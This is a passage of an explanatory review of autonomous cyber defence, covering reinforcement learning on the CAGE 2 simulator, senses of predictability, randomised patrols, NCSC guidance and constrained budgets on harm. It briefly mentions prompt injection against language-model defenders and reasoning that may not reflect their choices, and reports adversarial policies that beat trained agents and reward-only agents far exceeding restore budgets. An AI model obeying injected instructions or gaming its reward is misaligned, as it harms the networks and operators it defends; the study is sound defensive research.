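# Trustworthy reasoning in adversarial settings: constrained reinforcement learning and interpretable decisions in security

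## Security decisions as decision problems with an opponent

Autonomous cyber defence is software that monitors a computer network and acts to defend it without waiting for a person. It may disconnect a laptop, rebuild a server from a clean copy, or set up a fake service to waste an intruder's time. It is part of a wider effort to use machines to help protect systems, places and people from deliberate opponents. Because an opponent will try to mislead the software, researchers want it to behave predictably. They have pursued this in two main ways, by limiting what a learning agent may do and by expressing decisions in a form that people can read and check. Both start from a mathematical description of a security decision.

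Network defence continuously protects a running network. Alert triage sorts alarms, many of them false, so that analysts look at the serious ones first. Incident response begins once there is good evidence of an intrusion, and includes deciding which machines to disconnect and which to keep running. Patrol and surveillance planning is the physical counterpart, and involves deciding where to send guards or point cameras when a burglar may be watching the schedule. All four require repeated choices on incomplete information, against an opponent who wants the defender to choose badly.

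Research on agents that make such decisions themselves has concentrated on network defence, largely because free simulators let researchers compare results on the same tasks. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, name such benchmarks as one driver of the research and count more than 30 methods tried on the most popular one. Machine learning research for security as a whole is spread more widely. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security problems. Only seven dealt with autonomous cyber defence, compared with fifteen on intrusion detection and fifteen on crafting inputs that fool a detector.

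### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, the world changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The state is the full condition of the world at that step. For a network, this includes which machines the attacker holds and which services are running. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Training searches for a policy that earns as much total reward as possible over time.

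The standard formal version is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the world got there. The agent maximises the expected value of

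G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and so on. The discount factor settles how much the future counts. With γ = 0.99, the value McFadden and colleagues used in their network-defence experiments, a penalty of 10 that lies fifty steps ahead weighs about 6 today. With γ = 0.9 it would weigh 0.05, and training would give the agent almost no reason to prevent it.

A network defender never sees the full state. The matching model is the partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of observations and a rule for how likely each observation is in each state. The agent must then act on its history of observations, or on a belief, a probability for each possible hidden state. Suppose a defender puts the chance that an attacker has just broken into a certain server at 10 per cent. Its monitoring misses 5 per cent of break-ins (the miss rate in the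 simulator that McFadden and colleagues used) and, to keep the sum simple, never raises a false alarm. If the monitor stays silent, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0055

or roughly half a per cent. Silence is good news here, provided the 5 per cent is right.

For a toy problem, a program can keep a table with a value for every action in every state. A computer network has far too many states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, which can also respond to situations that were not in its training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, runs the agent through many rounds, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and clips each update so that the policy changes only a little.

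Learning from mistakes is a poor idea on a network that people depend on. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason defenders are normally trained in simulators, and adds that a defender's usefulness on a real network depends heavily on how well the simulator resembles one.

### The CAGE 2 scenario

CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is the simulator that recurs most often. Its best-known scenario is CAGE 2, the second in a series of public competitions. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the scenario's rules. A defending program, the blue agent, protects a small factory network of thirteen machines against an attacking program, the red agent. The network has three subnets: a user subnet with five ordinary machines, an enterprise subnet with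 three servers and the defender's own machine, and an operational subnet with three hosts and the operational server, which the factory cannot operate without.

Red starts each round, or episode, with a foothold on one user machine, User 0. To do serious damage, it has to discover other machines, find out which services they run, exploit a weakness, escalate its privileges to root access (full control of the machine), and disrupt the operational server, a move called Impact. Two scripted attackers do this. B-line starts with the network's layout and takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and works through each subnet, trying to take every machine before moving on. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, and is used to test whether Blue can leave a healthy network alone.

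Blue takes one action per step:

| Action | Effect | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | Broad sweep of the whole network | Changes nothing on it |
| Analyse | Close look at one machine | Uses up the step |
| Decoy | Fake service that stalls an attacker | Some decoys do not work on some machines |
| Remove | Throws Red off a machine | Fails once Red has root access |
| Restore | Returns a machine to a clean state, root access or not | Costs 1 point and interrupts service |

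Blue can aim eleven kinds of action (Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight kinds of decoy) at thirteen machines. With Monitor and Sleep, it has 145 possible actions. Its observations are sparse by comparison. The usual encoding, described in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), gives each machine four binary digits, 52 in all. They cover what Blue has noticed, such as a scan or an exploit, and how much access Red seems to have. In Hammar and colleagues' formal model, Blue knows its own decoys and which services are up, but not how far Red has got on any machine or what Red did last.

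At every step Blue receives the reward

R = −0.1 × (h − 1) − s − b − 10 × i

Here h is the number of ordinary hosts on which Red has root access, s is the number of servers on which it has root access, b is 1 if Blue used Restore in that step, and i is 1 if Red carried out Impact on the operational server. The "− 1" removes User 0 from the count, because Blue cannot clean that machine. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this rule exists to prevent trivial defences.

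In one example step, Red has root on User 0, two other user machines and one enterprise server. Blue restores a healthy machine because of a misleading alert, and Red does not reach the operational server. The score is −0.1 × (3 − 1) − 1 − 1 − 0 = −2.2, and the best possible score is zero. If Red also had root on the operational server and disrupted it in that step, the score would be −0.2 − 2 − 1 − 10 = −13.2.

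The weights reflect judgements about what matters. Restoring a server subtracts 1 from the reward but avoids a penalty of 1 for every step the server then stays clean, so it breaks even after one clean step. Restoring a user machine avoids a penalty of only 0.1 a step, so it takes ten clean steps to break even, ignoring where Red could have gone from there. A factory manager might well choose different weights. The software has not always applied the weights correctly either. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) found that only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty in the original code.

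Most entries in the competition used PPO in some form. Over 100 steps, the strongest defender against Meander averaged about −16.6, and a different entry did best against B-line, with about −11.4. Almost every entry achieved a perfect score of zero against Sleep. The top three entries got similar scores in quite different ways. Two relied on decoys, while the other analysed machines and removed Red before it could escalate. A policy's reward therefore measures how well it performs but gives little indication of what it will do next.

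### Uncertainty and adversity

Part of Blue's problem is uncertainty, because it does not know which machines Red holds and its alerts are imperfect. This kind of uncertainty has stable odds, so a defender can estimate them, collect more observations and do better on average. Adversity differs because an opponent chooses what the defender faces and can target the defender's weaknesses.

The silent monitor's 5 per cent miss rate is an average over break-ins. An attacker who finds out which technique the monitor misses will use only that one, and then silence carries no information. The probability of a break-in stays at 10 per cent, about eighteen times what the defender has calculated, although the monitor is working exactly as before. Such gaps are easy to leave in a defence. Emerson and colleagues found that the defender's observations picked up break-ins far less often on certain CAGE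 2 machines than on others.

McFadden and colleagues treat hidden information and changing opponents as separate problems. They suggest giving the agent a memory of recent observations to handle the first, and training it against varied or adapting attackers to handle the second; memory alone may not be enough against an attacker who has studied the agent.

The worst an attacker can do depends on what it knows, can see and can change, which the threat model specifies. B-line knows the structure of the network but not its current condition. It sees the results of its own actions. It can change the machines it reaches, but it cannot tamper with the defender's code, training or incoming alerts. Meander has the same powers but knows less. Neither studies the defender and revises its plan. A claim that an agent "defends the network" is incomplete without a threat model, since the claim may not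 hold against a slightly stronger attacker.

### The attacker as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything outside the agent. Hicks and colleagues point out that, for a blue agent, this includes the machines, the ordinary users and the adversary. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats the attacker as part of the environment's dynamics. Hammar and colleagues do the same by drawing the attacker's strategy from a fixed distribution.

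When the attacker's strategy is fixed, the rules of the environment don't change, so the ordinary theory of decision problems applies. This allowed Hammar and colleagues to prove that CAGE 2 has an optimal defender strategy that is deterministic, meaning that it involves no random choices. Fixed attackers also let different teams compare scores.

The price shows up in a much smaller problem. One guard must choose each night between a north gate and a south gate, and a burglar tries one of them. If the burglar picks north on 70 per cent of nights whatever the guard does, the best plan is to stand at the north gate every night and catch him 70 per cent of the time. Now let the burglar watch for a week before he starts. He goes south, and the same plan catches him never. The guard's best plan is now to toss a coin, which catches him half the time whatever he does. Against the fixed burglar the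 guard solves

max over policies of E[G | this attacker]

and against the watchful one

max over policies of the min over attackers of E[G].

The best defence against a fixed attacker can be nearly the worst against one who responds to it. A fixed attacker always leaves the defender with an optimal deterministic policy, but a responsive attacker may not, so the defender may need to randomize. A "provably optimal" defence is therefore optimal only against the attackers covered by the proof.

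Even switching from one scripted attacker to another can sharply lower a defender's score. McFadden and colleagues trained a PPO defender against B-line in MiniCAGE, a fast reimplementation of CAGE 2. It averaged −19.0 against B-line and −104.1 against Meander. Training on a random mix of the two improved the Meander score to −79.2 but lowered the B-line score to −40.2. Such a large drop can be avoided. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) reports scores of about −16 and −21 for defenders facing whichever of the two attackers they had not trained on, though the second result had a wide spread. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

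According to Kiely and colleagues, the design that did best in the original competition got round the problem by recognising the opponent. It used a specialist trained against each script and a selector that identified the attacker and handed control to the matching specialist. This is a clever solution for two known scripts, but the selector has no suitable specialist for a third kind of attacker. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) found in *Trident* that leading learned defenders lost heavily in simulation when an adaptive attacker replaced the usual scripted one.

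### Agents trained on one network and agents that read text

Not every autonomous defender learns in this way. *COHORT* (2026) distinguishes scripted agents, which run a fixed sequence of actions, and planning agents, which reason over a model of the network, from reinforcement-learning agents and agents built on large language models. Most of the questions about trust that follow apply only to the last two, which are quite different from each other.

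A typical CAGE 2 defender is a function with 52 inputs and 145 outputs. It represents a server only as the position of some digits in a list, and it learns only from rounds played on that one network. The standard design stops working if the factory adds machines. For example, the version of the scenario that Mujtaba and colleagues used has 16 machines and 178 possible actions, so a policy for the original network has too few outputs to run on it. Hicks and colleagues see an advantage in learning from interaction alone, because attackers often exploit the assumptions people made when designing a system, and an agent trained this way need not inherit them.

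A language-model agent has general knowledge from its training text. It reads a description of the situation, reasons about it in words, and names an action, so it does not need retraining merely because the network has grown. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) uses such models in CAGE 4, a later scenario in which a team of blue agents guards several connected networks and loses points whenever simulated staff cannot use them. Reading text also creates a new vulnerability, because an instruction hidden in a log file or an email may steer the model (prompt injection). In addition, the model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice.

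## What predictable behaviour means and why security roles are said to need it

People who ask for a predictable defender may mean any of five properties. An agent can have any one of these without the others, and one of the five is undesirable in a defender.

### Five senses of "predictable"

*Repeatability* means that the same input always gives the same action. A trained CAGE 2 defender is repeatable if it always takes the action it rates highest. Engineers value this because they can reproduce a fault and study it, but it helps them little in predicting what the agent will do next. The defender's input is 52 binary digits, which allow about 4.5 quadrillion combinations. Most never arise, but the rest are still too many for anyone to read through. Changing a single digit may also change the action.

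*Boundedness* means that the agent's actions stay within known limits. An agent that chooses at random between Monitor and Analyse is not repeatable, but its operator can be sure that it will never interrupt a service.

*Foreseeability* means that the operator can say in advance what the agent will do in a given situation. It depends on the operator as well as the agent. One way to measure it is to show operators different situations, ask them what the agent will do, and count the correct answers. Operators would do well if the agent followed a short written rule such as "restore any server that shows signs of root access", but they would probably do badly if it used a large neural network, even one whose behaviour is repeatable.

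*Consistency* means that performance varies little between runs. Suppose one defender scores −20 in every episode, while another scores −10 in 95 per cent of episodes and −210 in the rest. Both average −20, but only the first is consistent. Inconsistency can also come from random choices in training, so two agents trained the same way may behave differently.

*Exposure* means that the opponent can foresee the agent's action. It should be avoided, but it is close to foreseeability. If an operator can work out the agent's next move from a written rule, so can an attacker who obtains the rule and sees the same alerts. Patrol planners faced this problem long before anyone trained an agent to defend a network, and they found a fairly good way round it.

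### Randomised patrols

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints and when to send dog teams to each terminal. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the program. ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before choosing its own move. In ARMOR's model, the police commit to a set of probabilities, and an attacker has watched long enough to learn them. The program searches for the probabilities that make the attacker's best option as unattractive as possible, then draws each day's schedule at random from them.

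The guard with two gates in the earlier example did best by tossing a coin, because both gates mattered equally. Targets usually differ in value. Say that one patrol must cover either terminal A or terminal B, that an attack on A while it is unguarded costs the defender 8, that an attack on B costs 2, and that a patrol stops any attack it meets. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. If the patrol goes to A with probability p, an attack on A costs 8(1 − p) on average and an attack on B costs 2p. The defender's best choice makes the two equal:

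8(1 − p) = 2p, so p = 0.8

| Plan | Average loss if attacker picks A | Average loss if attacker picks B | Attacker's best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guard A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always guard B | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Toss a coin | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Guard A at random, 80 per cent of the time | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Fixed rota: A for four nights, then B | 8 on the fifth night | 2 on the first four | 8 |

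In the last two rows, the patrol goes to A equally often. The rota is five times worse because the attacker can tell which nights the patrol will be there.

The random plan keeps most of what an operator would want from predictability. The patrol is always at A or B, so its behaviour is bounded. The police know the odds, and the attacker gains nothing by knowing them too, so only the next draw has to stay secret. If the program records its random draws in a secure log, an auditor can later reproduce every decision.

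The lesson also applies to networks, but less strongly, because an attacker blocked on a network can often try again from another address, whereas one caught at an airport goes to prison. If each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of meeting a defence, and failure carries no penalty, ten independent attempts have an 89 per cent chance of getting past it at least once. Randomising therefore works best when the penalty for failure is high. Traps can increase that penalty. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports official British advice to put tripwires where no legitimate user would go, partly to use up an attacking agent's time and its limited number of attempts.

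Standard training gives an agent little reason to learn any of this, because the attackers in CAGE 2 are fixed and the agent loses nothing by being fully exposed to them.

### The argument for limits

Supporters of predictable defenders argue that defensive actions can themselves do damage, that the opponent chooses many of the situations in which the defender must act, and that policies with good average scores have failures an opponent can find. They conclude that, for a defender, limits on the worst behaviour matter more than a good average.

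The best-known support for the first premise is a software failure that did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on Windows machines. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new detection rule used a twenty-first input, but the software supplied only twenty. Falcon tried to read the missing input and crashed, and because part of it runs in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

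The outage supports only the first premise, because no attacker took part and no learning agent made a decision. It shows how much harm a defensive tool can do with the access it needs for its ordinary work. Sending a new rule to every customer at once is useful when an attack is spreading quickly, but here it also spread the fault. CrowdStrike's remedies included releasing such updates in stages, which limits the damage from a bad update even if bad updates remain just as common.

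The second premise changes what an average means. Write d(x) for how often situation x arises and L(x) for the loss when the defender meets it. The average loss is

Σ d(x) × L(x)

summed over all situations. Testing estimates this for one particular d, usually the mix of situations in the simulator. Suppose a policy behaves well except in one situation in 10,000, where it does 1,000 points of damage. Its average loss is 0.1, and most testers would be pleased with it. An attacker who can create that situation at will raises the loss to 1,000 without changing the policy at all.

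A familiar example is a system that locks an account after five wrong passwords. The rule is a sensible defence against password guessing, but an attacker can also use it to lock out the staff by entering five wrong passwords for each account, even though the system applies the rule correctly each time. Attackers can create only some situations, and the threat model should specify which ones. An attacker who can falsify the defender's alerts (an observation attack) can create many more.

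### Failures that an opponent can find

The third premise is empirical, and the best evidence for it comes from games. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, took agents that other researchers had trained to compete in simulated physical contests. They froze one agent, the victim, and used reinforcement learning to train a new opponent against it. This reverses the usual arrangement in network defence, because the defender is a fixed part of the attacker's environment.

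In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while another humanoid blocks its way. An ordinary trained blocker won 47 per cent of the time. A blocker trained to attack the runner won 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner, which had never met anything similar, fell over. Training the attackers took less than 3 per cent of the time steps used to train their victims. The runner coped much better when the researchers hid the attacker's position from it, which suggests that the attacker won because of what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it.

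Such attacks also work against very strong programs. KataGo plays Go far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained attacker that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. An early version won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon under computer scoring rules, which many Go players dismissed as a technicality. The later version lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo seems to detect the danger only when it is too late.

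The attacker is a poor Go player in general and loses to amateurs, which makes the result more useful as evidence because greater overall skill can't explain its wins over KataGo. People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the attack in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developers had already added hand-made examples of the ring position to its training. The researchers then tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91 per cent of games against the first defence, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Most of the reliable new attacks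 were variations on the same ring, so the retrained programs had learned to handle the examples they were shown without learning the general point that a ring can be captured.

A Go attacker has advantages that a criminal may not. It can play an enormous number of games against an exact copy of its victim without risking arrest when it loses. This kind of study is harder when a company trains its own defender and keeps it private than when it buys the same product as thousands of others, because an attacker can buy that product too. The *Trident* result suggests the same for network defenders, though only in simulation.

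### How much weight the conclusion can bear

Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that limits are always worth their price. Imagine two defenders. One costs its owner 1 point on a normal day, through needless interruptions, but 5,000 points whenever a certain rare situation arises. The other is more restricted. It costs 3 points on a normal day and never more than 50. If the rare situation comes up on a fraction q of days, the daily averages are

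1 + 4,999q for the first defender, and at most 3 + 47q for the second.

The restricted defender is the better choice once q exceeds about 0.0004, or roughly one day in seven years. The owner should therefore prefer the first defender if the situation arises by accident once in 10,000 days, but the restricted one if an attacker can cause it once a year. Even with such an attacker, the first defender might still be the better choice if the worst loss were smaller or the restriction costlier.

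Limiting what a defender does also doesn't, by itself, limit what happens to the network. A defender that does nothing stays within every limit on its actions, but the intruder can then take anything. The example above assumes that the 50-point ceiling covers losses caused by both the defender and the intruder, which is a much stronger guarantee than "the agent will never restore this server".

### The NCSC's account of September 2026

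Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the government on cyber security, has taken up much of this reasoning. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, opened the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. "Agentic" defence is defence by AI systems that carry out tasks themselves.

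Martin (2026) gives Chismon's reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Attackers get a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or fails, and automated tools do well with clear signals. Defenders often have no such signal. An attack that goes wrong may simply fail, but a defensive mistake affects a live system. A patch may take down the staff VPN, or a firewall rule may break part of the business. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

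The point about missing signals deserves more attention from people who train defenders in simulators. The CAGE 2 score depends on how many machines Red actually controls, but nobody has that count on a real network. Anyone training or testing an agent there has to estimate it from the same imperfect alerts the agent sees.

Chismon proposes that defenders estimate the risk of each kind of action and automate the least risky first. Martin gives the criteria as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders* lists potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability, which look like the same five under different names. If they are, "predictability" here means whether an action will have its intended effect once somebody has chosen it, whereas the five earlier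 senses of the word concern the agent's behaviour.

According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the lowest-risk tasks often involve advising a person without changing the system, such as summarising threat reports for analysts. The article also mentions searching an application for vulnerabilities before it goes live and passing the results to its developers, so that a mistake never reaches a customer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) likewise describes repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks as suitable for agentic AI.

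In CAGE 2, these criteria would rank Monitor and Analyse among the least risky actions and restoring the operational server among the most risky. The simulator's own score is much cruder, since it gives the same penalty for Restore whether Blue rebuilds an office laptop or the server the factory depends on.

Ranking actions is only useful if the ranking is right, and Chismon regards ensuring this as an open research problem. ITPro reports that he wants ways to prove deterministically that "low risk" actions really are low risk. His two examples are using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, and using it to take apart a system's software and establish every network call it could make.

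Traffic logs and software analysis would provide different evidence about whether a defender can safely close a port that appears to be unused. Three months of logs without traffic would reassure most administrators, but an annual payroll job might still need the port in the fourth month. Analysing the software could, in principle, rule that out by covering what the program can do as well as what it has done so far. This applies the same move from averages to limits to the effects of one action. The analysis would be hard for large programs, and harder for programs that take instructions from outside. The NCSC promised a research agenda on AI for defence, and in October *Introducing a new AI chapter in the NCSC research problem book* (Paul J and Brad A, 2026) announced a chapter on AI in its collection of open problems.

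### Speed, and limits that an attacker can use

The main objection to cautious defence is that it is slow, while attackers don't limit themselves in the same way. Much of the support for this objection comes from the NCSC itself. The Record quotes its view that attackers can already use AI to cut reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes. The NCSC also plans a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find weaknesses and respond to attacks in real time. If an intruder takes over a new machine every ten minutes, a defender that waits half an hour for approval loses three more machines.

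The strength of this objection depends partly on what attackers are doing. Martin noted in September 2026 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Infosecurity Magazine later described a surge in criminal use of automated attack tools, and cited a count of 10,848 services running them. According to the NCSC, these tools mostly exploit weaknesses such as default passwords and leaked credentials, which an organisation can fix in advance, without split-second decisions.

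Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag that attackers also have to control their agents, because an agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence can lead to an arrest. This is a fair correction, though it applies less to a state's hackers working from their own country. I think Krell's better reply is his practical suggestion that organisations approve certain classes of low-risk, reversible action in advance, with a tested way to undo them, and keep human approval for actions with broad or uncertain effects.

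A small calculation shows why this can be both fast and careful. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, w the cost of waiting if it is, and c the cost of isolating the machine if it isn't. If waiting would settle the matter, acting at once is better when

p × w > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + w)

If w is 30, the agent should isolate a laptop whose isolation costs 1 when the chance of an intrusion is above 3 per cent. For a server whose isolation costs 100, it should wait unless the chance is above 77 per cent. A single approval rule for both machines would be too slow for the laptop or too reckless for the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists reliable and explainable AI among that system's requirements, so its planners evidently think a fast system must still be careful.

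The other objection is that an attacker can exploit the limits. Suppose a defender may isolate at most five machines an hour, so that it can never shut down the whole office by mistake. An attacker who knows this can infect twenty machines at once. The defender isolates five immediately and five more after each hour, so the last five stay connected for three hours. A rule that it must never disconnect a particular server would be worse, because an attacker who knew the rule could hide on that server.

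Keeping the limits secret helps a little, but an attacker may work them out by watching, and former employees know them anyway. It is safer to design the limits as if the attacker has read them. The defender can vary its choices within the permitted range, as the airport patrols do, and it can call a person as soon as it reaches the five-machine limit. The owner can also set that number by weighing the harm to the business from an hour without those machines against the harm an intruder could do with the ones that stay connected.

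## Constraints as a budget on expected harm

An agent that earns a point for every intrusion it stops, and loses nothing for disruption, can score well by locking every account in the company. This keeps out intruders with stolen passwords, but it also locks out every employee. One fix is to subtract points for disruption, which requires deciding how many points a locked account is worth. A constraint instead counts disruption separately from the score and limits the total.

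### What agents do when only reward counts

A problem similar to the locked accounts occurs in simulation. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, studied CAGE 4, where five blue agents defend a network for 500 steps. Silva allowed them 50 restores per episode, as a rough stand-in for acceptable downtime. Agents trained on reward alone averaged between 311 and 430 restores, depending on the method, and went over the limit in every episode.

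Changing the reward can have unexpected results. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, trained a defender that could only place decoys, remove them or do nothing. The experts' reward deducted 20 points per decoy. A language model, asked to make the defender more proactive, changed the deduction to a bonus of 20 points. The new defender placed more decoys, but the attacker did damage sooner. In 95 per cent of episodes, the old defender held out for more than 15 steps and the new one for more than 11. Across nine combinations of rewards, this figure ranged from 10 to 18 steps, although the attacker followed the same script throughout. Each figure depends on the two or three worst of 50 test episodes, so the exact ranking of the combinations is not very reliable.

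In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) made a much larger comparison. They used MiniCAGE and Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator in which they varied the network from 2 to 50 machines. Some agents learned from dense rewards, which add up many penalties at each step, as the CAGE 2 formula does. Others learned from sparse rewards, which depend only on one or two clear outcomes. Scores under different rewards aren't comparable, so they judged every agent by the number of compromised machines per step, including any that the agent cleaned before the step ended. They trained 25 agents for each reward and set-up and tested each final policy over 1,000 episodes.

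| Reward in training | Compromised machines, Yawning Titan | Compromised machines, MiniCAGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 while the network is clean | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| +1 while clean, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Dense, with penalties for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

The worst outcome in Yawning Titan is the loss of every machine, and in MiniCAGE it is disruption of the operational server. The definition of "clean" in MiniCAGE allows for the attacker's permanent foothold in the user subnet. Punishing only the worst outcome works badly because a defender reaches it less often as it improves, and so has less to learn from.

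In MiniCAGE, the simplest reward has a small advantage but a serious drawback. Its agents let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. However, they let the attacker gain full control of enterprise machines only 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8. A factory owner could reasonably prefer either agent, depending on how much an hour's stoppage costs.

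Bates and colleagues also report that sparse rewards make agents use costly actions sparingly. In MiniCAGE, the simplest reward reduced restores from about 86 to 66 in 100 steps. But in Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents with the same reward restored a machine in all 100 steps. This worked well in the simulator because constant restores carried no penalty. A reward that leaves out disruption therefore can't be relied on to limit it.

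### Reward and cost as separate scores

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with a cost c for each step and a budget d. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, write the problem as

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J_R is its expected total reward and J_C is its expected total cost. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, as in *CSPO* (2026). Silva used three. Besides the 50 restores, an episode could include at most 10 responses without visible evidence of an attack and 20 changes to traffic controls.

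Harm is measured in its own unit, such as hours of outage, so nobody has to convert it into reward points. Somebody still has to choose the budget, but a manager can discuss a figure like three hours a month.

Some versions of the CMDP discount future cost when computing the total, just as they discount future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an outage at the end of a 500-step episode would count for less than 1 per cent of the same outage at the start. A budget in real hours needs a discount factor of 1 for cost. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses this factor in its constrained baselines.

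### Isolate or watch

Suppose that a defender has two options at each alert. Isolating the machine earns 10 points and costs 1 hour of outage. Watching it earns 4 points and costs nothing. The budget is 0.3 hours per alert, on average. If the defender isolates with probability p, then

average reward = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, and average cost = p.

Expected reward rises with p, so the best choice is the largest p the budget allows. The defender should isolate at random in 30 per cent of alerts, which gives an expected reward of 4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8.

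This case is easy enough to solve by eye. Larger problems need the Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price λ, called the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

A policy that stays within budget makes the bracket zero or negative, so L is at least as large as its reward. The highest value of L over all policies is therefore a ceiling on what any policy within budget can earn. Each price gives a different ceiling, and the lowest is the most informative. Here

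L = 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.3) = 4 + 0.3λ + (6 − λ)p.

| Price λ per hour of outage | Choice that maximises L | Ceiling on reward within budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Always isolate | 10 |
| 4 | Always isolate | 7.2 |
| 6 | Any mixture | 5.8 |
| 8 | Never isolate | 6.4 |

The lowest upper bound is 5.8, at a Lagrange multiplier of 6. Isolating 30 per cent of the time achieves exactly 5.8, so no policy within the budget does better. The multiplier also gives the marginal value of the budget. Raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 hours would earn another 0.6 points per alert.

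The table shows why a fixed penalty is a poor substitute for a budget, however carefully it is tuned by hand. With a penalty of 5.9 points per hour, the best policy isolates at every alert and causes more than three times the permitted outage. With a penalty of 6.1, it never isolates. At exactly 6, every mixture of these two policies earns the same, so the agent has no reason to settle on 30 per cent.

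The attacker here is fixed, so the need to randomise comes from the budget. The best deterministic policy within the budget is to watch every time, which earns 4. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI* (Wei, 2026) lists the need for random policies among the basic differences between constrained and ordinary reinforcement learning.

This is awkward for operators. Two identical alerts on the same morning may get different treatment, and if the person whose laptop went offline asks why, the explanation is a random draw. Switching off the randomness after training makes faults easier to reproduce, but it also changes the policy. An agent that always takes its most probable action would only watch, and its average would drop from 5.8 to 4. If the budget had been 0.6, the same switch would make it isolate every time and exceed the budget by two thirds.

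Better information lets the defender gain more from the same budget. Suppose half the alerts are strong, where isolating gains 9 points over watching, half are weak, where it gains 3, and the defender can tell them apart. The average gain is still 6. The defender now uses its whole budget on the strong alerts, isolates in 60 per cent of them, and earns 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.7.

### When an attacker can create alerts

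When a budget is set per alert, the total harm it allows grows with the number of alerts. A budget of 0.3 hours of outage per alert allows the defender 30 hours of outage on a day with 100 alerts. An attacker who adds 900 convincing false alarms raises that allowance to 300 hours, and the defender can cause all 300 while still complying with the budget.

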